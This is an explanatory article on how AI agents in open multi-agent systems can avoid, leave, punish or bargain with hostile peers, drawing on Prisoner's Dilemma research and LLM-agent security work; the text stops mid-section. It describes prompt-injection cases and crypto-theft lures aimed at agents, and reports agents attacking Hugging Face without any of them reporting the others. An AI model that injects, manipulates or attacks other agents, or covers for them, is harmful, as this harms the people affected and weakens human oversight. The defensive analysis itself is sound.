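# Avoiding or engaging adversarial agents in multi-agent systems

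## What an adversarial agent is and what another agent can do about it

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions and affect one another by exchanging messages or changing a shared environment. These agents may keep private information and may pursue either their own objectives or those of someone who delegated a task to them. Some systems are closed teams with a single job. Others are open, so an agent can meet unfamiliar agents whose aims conflict with its own. It can then avoid the hostile agent or engage with it, and the drawbacks of each choice depend on whether it has judged the other agent correctly.

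Most recent work is about language-model agents, which are large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools that let them act as well as write. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, had their own email accounts, persistent storage and a private chat server.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from "non-principal agents", such as an agent that negotiates for the other party to a deal. Claude should treat these agents with basic courtesy as long as they return it, but it is not required to obey them.

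In a communication graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow from i to j means that j receives i's messages. These messages are mostly ordinary text, which makes prompt injection possible. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this as placing instructions in external content to try to make a model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing with text that pushes the agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. Agents that communicate are inherently exposed to this problem, since one agent's output is another's input. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 injection attacks in the first 72 hours of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents modelled on Reddit.

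### Four kinds of troublesome peer

Agents in an open system compete for work, money and computing resources, and competition alone is not a sign of hostility. In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička use an idea from the economics of crime and war to distinguish competitive actions from adversarial ones. They define social welfare as the sum of all agents' utilities. A competitive action improves the actor's own position without reducing social welfare. An adversarial action greatly reduces social welfare, even though the actor could have avoided the loss and been as well off, or nearly so.

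Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The first is worth 10 to the agent and a total of 100 to everyone, including the agent. The second is worth 11 to the agent and a total of 40 to everyone. Choosing the second is adversarial, and Rehák and his co-authors would call it rationally adversarial because the agent gains by it. If the second action were worth only 9 to the agent, choosing it would be irrationally adversarial. An agent with no alternative is not adversarial, however much damage it does.

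They count an adversarial action as intentional if the agent knew that the better alternative existed, and as unintentional otherwise. They define an adversarial agent more loosely, as any agent that has ever performed an adversarial action, intended or not. This definition is too wide for deciding how to treat a peer, because an agent that made one mistake would be labelled adversarial permanently. It is more useful to define an adversarial agent narrowly, as one that knowingly acts against the interests of another agent, that agent's principal or the shared system.

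Some agents are adversarial from the start because whoever deployed them wanted to cause harm. Zenity Labs, a security research group, recorded an agent on a live platform posting an emotional story to lure other agents to threads full of instructions for stealing cryptocurrency.

A compromised agent, by contrast, was honest until an attacker's message or code changed its behaviour. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, models this by adding malicious text to one agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and leaving the other agents unchanged. Messages from a neighbouring agent can also compromise an agent. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for such systems, counts an agent as compromised if it received messages with adversarial content and adopted the position they promoted.

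Some agents are faulty without being adversarial. *MAS-Shield* (2025) distinguishes a model's own failures, such as hallucinations and reasoning errors, from takeover by an attacker. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a faulty agent as one that follows the agreed protocol but still sends wrong answers. It may recover after reading better answers.

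The last kind is honest and competent, but its instructions happen to conflict with another agent's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three coding agents that each had to rewrite the same program in a different language and soon took one another for saboteurs.

The right remedy depends on which of these four an agent has met. An operator may be able to clean a compromised agent's memory, a faulty agent may need only a second attempt, and two principals can sort out conflicting orders. None of these remedies helps against a peer whose principal wants the harm. But an agent sees only its peers' messages and their effects, so the four cases look much the same to it. Lee and colleagues assume that reliable agents cannot tell faulty neighbours from adversarial ones. Rehák and colleagues explain that utilities are private, so other agents cannot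 check whether the actor had a harmless alternative or how much utility it would have lost by choosing it. Each agent has to work out for itself who caused a common loss, and Rehák and colleagues do not expect the agents to agree. They also note that an agent that sees further than its peers may accept a loss now to move the whole system to a better state, and that peers who cannot see the later benefit may read this as an attack.

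Inspecting messages more closely has limited benefit. OpenAI compares detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A careless test can also flag an agent for the wrong trait, and *PropGuard* instructs its diagnosing model not to mark an agent as compromised for showing genuine uncertainty or weighing several views.

### The available responses

Schroeder de Witt writes that cooperation in many systems depends on detecting adversarial actions and then avoiding or sanctioning them. Avoidance covers any response that reduces contact with a peer or the peer's influence, and engagement covers any response that acts on or with the peer. The first five rows below are forms of avoidance, ordered from slightest to most complete, and the other five are forms of engagement, ordered from mildest to most violent.

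| Response | What the agent does | What happens if the peer was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Gives the peer's messages less weight | Some good information goes to waste |
| Refuse | Declines the request or the deal | The agent forgoes that deal's gain |
| Refuse and warn | Declines and tells other agents why | The peer may lose its other partners too |
| Isolate | Has the system or its operator cut the peer's links | The whole system loses a working member |
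| Leave | Withdraws from the interaction | The agent forgoes all later gains from it |
| Question | Asks for reasons, evidence or the peer's orders | Both lose a little time |
| Bargain | Offers something in return for better behaviour | The agent may pay for what it would have had free |
| Punish | Imposes a cost for bad behaviour | The peer may retaliate |
| Deceive | Feeds the peer false information | An honest peer acts on falsehoods |
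| Counterattack | Damages or disables the peer | An innocent principal bears the damage |

An agent can discount a peer's answers without disconnecting from it. In Lee and colleagues' protocol, each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers. It ignores the worst of those it rates below its own, up to a fixed number, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The agent considers ignored neighbours again in the next round. The communication graph limits how many answers an agent should be allowed to ignore, because an agent that has three neighbours and may ignore three can be left with only its own answer.

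An agent can refuse an adversarial agent's requests without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside emails, documents and other agents' messages as information, never as commands it must obey, and allows it to be suspicious of another agent that is clearly adversarial. An agent can also warn others. Zenity Labs found that some of the agents that came across the cryptocurrency bait pointed out the scheme and tried to alert the others. Isolating an adversarial agent requires someone who controls the links between agents. An agent can leave as long as it has somewhere to go, and the value of leaving depends on the exit payoff, which is what the agent earns per round if it leaves.

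Bargaining has the strongest theoretical case of any form of engagement. Rehák and colleagues take the argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war destroys value, so there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Similarly, agents harmed by a rationally adversarial peer can compensate it for stopping and still be better off. The argument fails when the parties cannot divide or transfer what they are fighting over, and it is weaker when each side hides or misstates what it wants. It also assumes that the peer responds to offers, and a broken agent may not.

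An agent can report to a human whichever of the listed responses it chooses. For example, it can refuse and report, or keep the peer talking and report. Reporting does nothing to the peer directly, and it passes the decision to someone who may know things the agent does not, such as what orders the peer has. Agents do not reliably report. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that there is so far no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to report or stop the others, though he cautions that many details of the incident were still unclear.

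### When to deal with a stranger

An agent that cannot tell what kind of peer it faces has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the peer is hostile. Dealing with an honest peer gains b, dealing with a hostile one loses c, and refusing gives 0. The expected value of dealing is (1 − p)b − pc. This is above zero exactly when

p < b/(b + c).

With b = 2 and c = 18, the limit is 2/20, or 10%. The agent should deal with a stranger who is 5% likely to be hostile and refuse one who is 15% likely to be.

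The rule is crude because it assumes that refusing to deal does no harm, which is often untrue. If turning away an honest peer loses a further 2 in goodwill, the limit rises to 4/22, about 18%. The rule also shows that reducing the possible loss can make dealing safe, as better detection can. OpenAI recommends designing systems so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds, for instance by capping the refunds that a customer-service agent can grant. If such a cap reduces c from 18 to 2, the limit rises from 10% to 50%, and the agent can deal with peers it trusts much less.

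Most of the difficulty is in estimating p. Suppose that 2% of peers are hostile, and that a detector flags 90% of hostile peers and 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 peers, it flags 18 of the 20 hostile agents and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged peers, about 27%, are hostile.

People who rely on the 90% figure tend to miss this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects computer break-ins. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), put the required false alarm rate at about 1 in 100,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

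The detector in the example is still useful for deciding which peers to refuse. Without it, the 2% base rate is under the 10% limit, so the agent deals with everyone and earns 980 × 2 − 20 × 18 = 1,600. If it refuses the flagged peers, it deals with 931 honest agents and 2 hostile ones and earns 1,826. The same flag is a poor basis for responses that harm their target, such as isolation or a counterattack. These would hit 49 honest agents for every 18 hostile ones, so they must do at least 2.7 times as much good when the flag is right as harm when it is wrong. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, about 87% of the peers that failed both would be hostile, compared with about 27% of those that failed the first. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both checks read the same messages.

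The 2% is an assumption, and it may be too low for open platforms. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found toxic, manipulative or malicious material in 18.28% of posts on Moltbook. The share of hostile agents could be much smaller, because this figure counts posts rather than agents and includes mere rudeness, and the study also documents coordinated campaigns that can produce thousands of posts in minutes. If 18% of agents were hostile, about 80% of flagged peers would be hostile, and by the rule above an agent without a detector should refuse every stranger.

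### When the same agents meet again

Looking at a single decision ignores how a response affects later behaviour. The standard model of this effect is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
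| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). An agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. But two agents that both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

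Defecting once against a cooperator is not clearly adversarial in Rehák and colleagues' sense, because it lowers the joint payoff only from 6 to 5 and the defector gains 2. In repeated play the same defection can count as adversarial, because Rehák and colleagues include expected future dealings in an agent's utility. If one defection leads to lasting mutual defection, the joint payoff drops from 6 to 2 in every later round, and the defector ends up worse off.

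A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner does and answers defection with defection. The best-known version, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It rewards good partners and limits what a bad one can take, but it is sensitive to false positives. If one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it retaliates, and the other retaliates in turn. They then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 each instead of the 3 they had been getting.

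If a partner learns, its good conduct so far is also weak evidence of how it will behave later. Schroeder de Witt describes an agent trained with Model-Free Opponent Shaping that played tit-for-tat until a simpler learner cooperated consistently, then alternated between extortion and outright defection.

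## Leaving a partner who defects: the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exit option

Tit-for-tat limits what a persistent defector can take, but the agent still has to keep playing with the defector. After the first betrayal, both players defect in every round and earn 1 each. An agent that can leave does better by leaving whenever its exit payoff is above 1.

Game theorists study this choice with the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players can cooperate, defect or leave. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the standard version. If either player leaves, both receive the exit payoff, written σ. With the payoffs from the basic game, the table becomes:

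| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | σ, σ |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | σ, σ |
| Agent leaves | σ, σ | σ, σ | σ, σ |

The exit payoff σ lies between the payoffs for mutual defection (P = 1) and mutual cooperation (R = 3), so T > R > σ > P > S. If σ were below 1, an agent would prefer mutual defection to leaving, and if it were above 3, two cooperators would both be better off leaving.

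### When agents meet only once

The option to leave protects an agent from betrayal, but it gives nobody a reason to cooperate in a single meeting. Suppose leaving earns σ = 2, and a partner who stays cooperates with probability x. Cooperating then earns 3x on average, and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defecting always earns more than cooperating, so agents that copy whatever earns the most stop cooperating. Once fewer than a quarter of partners cooperate, leaving earns the most.

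*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a well-mixed population, in which any agent can meet any other. In its simplified game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator (b is between 1 and 2), and an agent that leaves earns ε (between 0 and 1). An agent earns 0 in all other cases, including when it stays and its partner leaves. Strategies that earn more than the population average spread. If x is now the share of cooperators in the population, cooperating earns x, defecting earns bx and leaving earns ε. These dynamics have four equilibria: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, everyone leaves, or cooperators and leavers mix. Only the one in which everyone leaves is stable, and this holds for any positive ε, however small.

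Promises do little to change this. Song and Han let players accept a joint commitment before the game. The exit option made them slightly more willing to accept, but once players had to give up any payoff to commit, cooperation fell almost to zero and leaving became widespread. Rewards for keeping the commitment did produce cooperation, but when any committed player who did not defect could receive the reward, some players committed, left and collected it. Rewarding only cooperation prevented this, though the looser rule could give a higher total payoff when the payoff for leaving was high.

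Some evidence points to the same pattern in people. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Haesevoets and others in which leaving mostly replaced defection. Cooperation rose as a share of the games people played but fell overall because so many players left.

### When agents deal only with their neighbours

Shen and colleagues also simulated agents on a lattice, a grid on which each agent plays only its four neighbours and tends to copy those who earn more. Cooperators can survive there in clusters. When ε was above about 0.52, just over half the reward for mutual cooperation, leavers took over the grid. Below that, four other outcomes appeared:

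| Outcome | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors coexist | Low temptation (b below about 1.04), for most exit payoffs |
| Defectors take over | Higher temptation, with an exit payoff of zero or less |
| All three types coexist | Higher temptation, with most positive exit payoffs |
| Cooperators take over | A narrow strip just below 0.52, wider when b is above about 1.90 |

When all three types coexist, their numbers rise and fall in a cycle. Defectors spread among cooperators until there are few left to exploit. Leavers then do better than defectors, and cooperators in turn spread among the leavers. Cooperators take over if the surge of leavers wipes out the defectors while a few cooperators survive. If the exit payoff is a little higher, the cooperators die out first and only leavers remain.

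A designer cannot predict the effect of an exit option from the payoffs alone, because it also depends on the shape of the network. On a randomly rewired network with b = 1.4, the cycles grew so large that leavers sometimes went extinct. Defectors then took over at exit payoffs between 0.30 and 0.35, even though payoffs that high should have favoured leaving. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the hubs mostly cooperated, and with b = 2 leavers took over only when the exit payoff exceeded about 0.91.

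### When play continues

Repeating the game gives agents a reason to cooperate, because a defector can lose future cooperation. Shen and colleagues modelled this in a well-mixed population where cooperators play tit-for-tat and the game ends after each round with probability q. Full cooperation is then stable if the expected number of rounds, 1/q, exceeds b. Universal exit also remains stable, so the outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies. When there are hardly any defectors, cooperators spread only if their initial share is above ε.

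What leaving is worth also depends on what happens next. In Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, leaving is permanent. Nobody finds a new partner, and both players earn a solitary payoff z in every later round. Using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they study conditional cooperators who leave for good after a defection. Let β be the chance that play continues after each round. Among such cooperators, a cooperator averages 3 per round. A defector earns 5 once and z afterwards, which averages 5(1 − β) + βz. Defecting does not pay if

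z < 5 − 2/β.

With β = 0.9 the limit is about 2.78, and with β = 0.75 it is about 2.33. If z = 2.5, conditional cooperators win when β = 0.9, but when β = 0.75 the population settles at 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. Raising the exit payoff means a victim loses less by leaving, but it also gives the defector more once the victim has gone.

Agents may instead be able to sit out for a while and return to the same partners. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) simulated groups of three who could contribute to a common pot, contribute nothing, or sit out a round. Cooperation reached about 94%, but stayed low under the same conditions when players had to take part or met only once. Three families of strategies, less than 1% of those available, dominated the population more than 96% of the time. These strategies keep cooperating after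 a round in which everyone cooperated, and respond to defection with a sequence of sitting out and defecting. Without them, cooperation dropped to 71.5%.

A group that uses these strategies also returns to cooperation within three rounds of an error, while an agent that leaves for good loses an honest partner after one misread move.

The threat of leaving may matter even when nobody carries it out. Shen and colleagues took inspiration from the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who argued in 1990 that farmers in China's rural communes were more likely to free ride once they lost the right to leave in 1958, and that this contributed to the famine that followed. Other economists dispute his explanation, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to settle the dispute with their model.

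### When the agent can find a new partner

A simple strategy for this setting is to cooperate with everyone and leave anyone who defects. Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, tested it in a simulation, where it succeeded against a variety of rivals, including tit-for-tat. Because the strategy never defects, it cannot get drawn into the alternating retaliation that tit-for-tat can fall into.

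Suppose that σ = 2 and an agent has ten rounds left with a known defector. It has three options:

- Staying and defecting back earns 10 × 1 = 10.
- Sitting out earns 10 × 2 = 20.
- Rematching once earns 30 if the new partner cooperates throughout. If the new partner defects, the agent earns 0 in the first round, then sits out the other nine and earns 18.

If x is the chance that the new partner cooperates, rematching earns 30x + 18(1 − x) on average, which is more than 20 when x exceeds 1/6. An agent should therefore try a stranger even if most strangers are likely to defect, because a cooperative partner raises its score in all ten rounds, while a defector lowers it in only one.

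The limit rises as fewer rounds remain. With N rounds left it is 2/(N + 2), so the new partner must be at least 50% likely to cooperate when two rounds remain. The limit also rises if finding a new partner takes time. With ten rounds left, a search that takes one round, in which the agent earns nothing, raises it from about 17% to 36%.

Models often leave out the time it takes to find a new partner. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein prove that leaving a partner who fails to move in time has a positive expected gain if at least one other player might be cooperative and rematching is instantaneous. They concede that instantaneous rematching is unjustifiable in any realistic setting. In their general game, unpaired players wait for the next random matching.

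Leaving at the first defection may also be too hasty. *Using an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Exit Option to Study Alliance Behavior* examined how a firm should treat an opportunistic business partner, through a tournament and a simulation. The results favoured giving the partner a second chance, then deciding whether to stay based on the value of the next best alternative.

### Where the defector goes next

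The main objection to leaving is that it frees the defector as well as the victim. The defector can move on to a new partner who knows nothing about it, a strategy biologists call roving. This is a particular problem under conditional dissociation, the standard model of leaving and rematching. As *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) describes the model, any dissatisfied player can break up the group after each round, and all its members return to a pool for random rematching. Satisfied cooperators stay together, so they are missing from the pool.

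The pool deteriorates quickly. For example, in a large population where 80 of every 100 agents cooperate until someone defects on them and the other 20 always defect, every pair that includes a defector splits up after one round.

| Round | Cooperators' share of the pool | Cooperators cheated, per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 44% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 31% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 19% | 3.8 |

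After the fifth round, cooperators make up 16% of the pool, just below the limit of 1/6, so an agent with ten rounds left should stop looking, even though 80% of all agents are cooperators. Over the five rounds, defectors cheat cooperators about 40 times, compared with 16 if every victim had stayed and defected back, because leaving exposes other agents to the defectors. But leaving helps most victims in the end, since about 76 of the 80 cooperators now have a lasting partner, compared with 64 if the victims had stayed.

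Research finds that conditional dissociation, which means leaving a partner after a defection, does not eliminate defectors. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) summarises earlier work in which defectors coexist with players who leave, and *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016) reports the same result in theory and in an experiment. The option to leave can still benefit the population as a whole. *Repeated games with partner choice* points out that defectors can also use it to escape punishment, but finds substantially more cooperation in simulations with the option than without it, partly because cooperators end up playing with one another.

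Population size affects how long a defector can keep moving to new partners. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues argue that defectors can escape punishment in large populations but risk isolation in small ones. The point about large populations comes from Dugatkin's work on defectors who travel between isolated groups. Their own simulations cover only the small case, with a single population, usually of 30 players.

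In this model, each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff it expects from each other player, makes offers to the best prospect and refuses anyone whose estimate is below a minimum. In the standard setting, the estimate starts at 3, the minimum is 1.6, and each new payoff gets a weight of 30%. A cooperator's estimate of a partner falls to 2.1 after the first betrayal and 1.47 after the second, so it tolerates one betrayal and then refuses to play with that partner. With partner choice, nearly all populations reached full cooperation or a state in which players defected on each other about once and cooperated afterwards. With random partners, many got stuck at lower levels of cooperation.

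Less forgiving players sometimes did much worse. When players gave new payoffs a weight of 60%, they refused a partner after one defection, and some populations ended with every player isolated. Ashlock and colleagues, who call these isolated players wallflowers, found that the problem disappeared when they doubled the population to 60 and lengthened the tournament. They attribute this to the larger number of cooperative strategies present at the start. When they let the minimum acceptable payoff evolve, players typically became intolerant of a single defection, and average payoffs were generally lower than with the fixed minimum of 1.6.

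Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, tested partner choice on 150 paid volunteers at Korea University, in four 20-round sessions of 35 to 40 people. In every round, the volunteers proposed games to as many as 20 others, and a pair played only if both had proposed. They could treat each partner differently, and they could see how recent partners had treated them over the last three rounds. They lost points for taking on extra partners, and the deduction was twice as large in two of the sessions.

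Over the first 19 rounds, an average of 60% of moves were cooperative in the low-cost sessions and 76% in the high-cost ones. Cooperation rose over time, then fell to 21% in the final round, when nobody had a future partnership to lose. About 96% of links between two cooperators survived to the next round, compared with 21% of links between a cooperator and a defector and 14% of links between two defectors. Cooperators dropped defectors. Defectors often left even cooperative partners to look for new victims, but other players accepted fewer and fewer of their proposals. As a result, defectors earned more than cooperators early on but less later.

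This is good evidence that roving can fail in a small group whose members remember their partners. The study had no comparison group without partner choice, although Sohn and colleagues note that cooperation usually declines in experiments with fixed partners. The study also had a fixed set of participants, so defectors eventually ran short of people they had not cheated. A defector who could keep returning under new names could cheat the same people again without being recognized.

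Exclusion was also hard to reverse. Early defectors who later tried to cooperate often failed to find partners, because cooperators already had enough links with one another. An honest agent that lost its partners through a mistake could face the same problem.

### Leaving compared with punishing

An agent that punishes a defector gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. Unlike leaving, punishment may reform the defector and so protect the defector's next partner too. Whether punishing is better than leaving depends largely on how likely the defector is to reform.

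With ten rounds left and σ = 2, the agent could also stay for one round, defect, and give up 1 point to punish its partner, earning nothing that round. Let y be the chance that the partner cooperates from then on. If it does, the agent earns 27 over the remaining nine rounds. If not, the agent sits out and earns 18. Punishing is therefore worth 18 + 9y, while rematching is worth 18 + 12x, where x is the share of potential partners who cooperate. Punishing is better than rematching only if y is more than 4/3 of x, which is impossible when x is 80%. When x is only 16%, sitting out all ten rounds earns 20, slightly more than rematching, so punishing is the best option if y is above 2/9, or about 22%. If the agent also loses 4 points to retaliation when the partner does not reform, y must be above 46%.

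Experiments give some reason to doubt that punishment reforms people this often. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had players with unequal power to punish meet in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. Shen and colleagues note that experiments on punishment more generally conflict on whether it promotes cooperation.

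Barclay and Raihani (2016), in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, start from the prediction that punishment should be more common when people cannot leave a bad partner. Arai et al. (2022) tested a related idea on 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, varying a cue that players could switch partners. Participants who thought that people in their own society had many opportunities to find new partners punished less and reciprocated more. Participants noticed the experimental cue, but it did not govern their behaviour, so the study does not show that adding an exit option to a game immediately reduces punishment.

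People also seem to use different evidence when deciding whether to punish a partner and whether to leave. In an experiment by Martin and Cushman (2015), the person dividing a reward could intend one outcome and produce another. Some recipients could then punish or reward that person, while others could switch to a new partner. Punishment and reward depended more on the outcome, while switching depended almost entirely on the intention. A partner who causes a loss by accident is therefore more likely to be punished than left.

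Group bias also affected punishment more than rejection in two studies by Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024). Participants responded to one member of their own group and one outsider, with groups based on a trivial distinction in the first study and on political views in the second. Participants who could cut the other player's bonus punished outsiders more than members of their own group. Others could instead refuse to deal with that player again, and group membership made no difference to whom they rejected.

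## Bargaining with an extortionate or manipulative partner

An agent that can leave a persistent defector usually should. The choice is harder with an extortionate partner, which cooperates often enough to be worth keeping but takes most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can impose such a split on the other.

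A player's surplus is what it earns above the payoff for mutual defection, P. The extortioner chooses a factor χ (the Greek letter chi) of at least 1 and enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff and s_Y is the partner's. If χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

### How the extortioner enforces the split

The extortioner only has to remember the last round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy enforces χ = 3:

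| Last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows how far each outcome departs from a 3:1 split, and dividing it by 26 gives the probability that the extortioner changes its move. After cooperating, it switches to defection with probability 4/26 if the partner also cooperated and 13/26 if the partner defected. After defecting, it switches to cooperation with probability 7/26 if the partner cooperated and keeps defecting if the partner also defected.

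In a long game, the extortioner switches to defection as often as it switches back to cooperation. The entries in the middle column therefore average zero over the game, which is equivalent to s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). The partner can change how often each outcome occurs, but it cannot change this average. Press and Dyson prove the general result with a determinant that equals zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat is the fair member of the family, with χ = 1.

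Suppose the partner always cooperates, and the extortioner cooperates in a share c of rounds. The extortioner's switches from cooperation to defection balance its switches back when 4c = 7(1 − c), so c = 7/11. The partner earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round, and the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73.

The partner cannot do better by changing its play, because any change that lowers the extortioner's score by 3 points also lowers the partner's by 1. Remembering more of the game does not help either. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that kept making small changes to raise its payoff against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, which leaves the partner with 1.59.

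Extortion is also hard to spot. In the example with χ = 3, the extortioner cooperates in 64% of rounds, and the joint payoff is 5.64, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Rehák and colleagues' test for adversarial actions is based on a large loss of social welfare, so this extortion would barely show up. The losses become larger when the partner resists.

### How an exit limits the demand

Press and Dyson's players cannot leave. The arithmetic below is not theirs, but combines their formula with the exit payoff σ. A partner that always cooperates earns

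s_Y = 1 + 10/(2 + 3χ).

If σ = 2, the partner is better off staying only while 10/(2 + 3χ) is at least 1, so any χ above 8/3 drives it away. A demand of χ = 3 is just over the limit, since it leaves the partner 1.91. Other exit payoffs give other limits:

| Exit payoff | Highest χ the partner will accept | Extortioner's payoff at that χ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.67 | 4.17 |
| 1.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
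| 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 2.50 | 1.56 | 3.33 |

Each extra point the partner can get by leaving raises its guaranteed payoff by one point and lowers the extortioner's payoff by only two thirds of a point. An extortioner that cares about its own payoff should give way, because it earns 3.67 if it lowers χ to 8/3 and only 2 if the partner leaves. The threat of leaving is weaker if the extortioner can easily find another victim.

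### What people do against extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing the number of rounds or that the opponent was a program. The game used the usual payoffs, with each point worth 10 cents.

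Two of the four programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The other two were generous and linked the two payoffs just as tightly, but never earned more than their partner over a long game. All four programs gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round.

The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing against generous programs.

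Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs. They averaged 19.2 cents (χ = 3) and 20.8 cents (χ = 1.5) a round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 for the generous programs. Students in the χ = 3 group received €17.65 on average, including a €10 attendance fee, so they earned about 13 cents a round from the game. Under Press and Dyson's formula, they would have earned about 19 cents a round by always cooperating, and the program would have earned about 37. Not always cooperating therefore cost the students roughly 6 cents a round and the program about 18.

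Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity may also explain much of this behavior. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and the extortionate programs defected in the first round and cooperated less. A student could have responded to each defection by defecting, without noticing the overall pattern.

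The students could not have won better terms, because the programs never changed their strategies. Human extortioners can change theirs, but they don't always. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. Their partners often defected when exploited, which lowered the extortioners' earnings from the game. The extortioners still did not become more cooperative in the later rounds, because the bonus made extortion worthwhile.

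Other experiments suggest that the success of extortion depends on the game. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In other games, their attempts led cooperation to break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in a stronger position averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not. Their partners earned 16.1 cents with extortion and 22.1 without it.

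### Partners that do not yield

Press and Dyson assume that the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the partner adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) instead fix the partner's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They look for "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. To get the highest payoff, the extortioner then has to lower its extortion factor χ to 1 and split the gains equally.

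One such partner plays a generous strategy that enforces s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3). When payoffs fall below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, the partner's shortfall is twice the extortioner's. Since the extortioner also enforces an equation, the only possible payoffs are the pair that satisfies both. The table compares this partner with one that always cooperates, using the formulas from the two papers.

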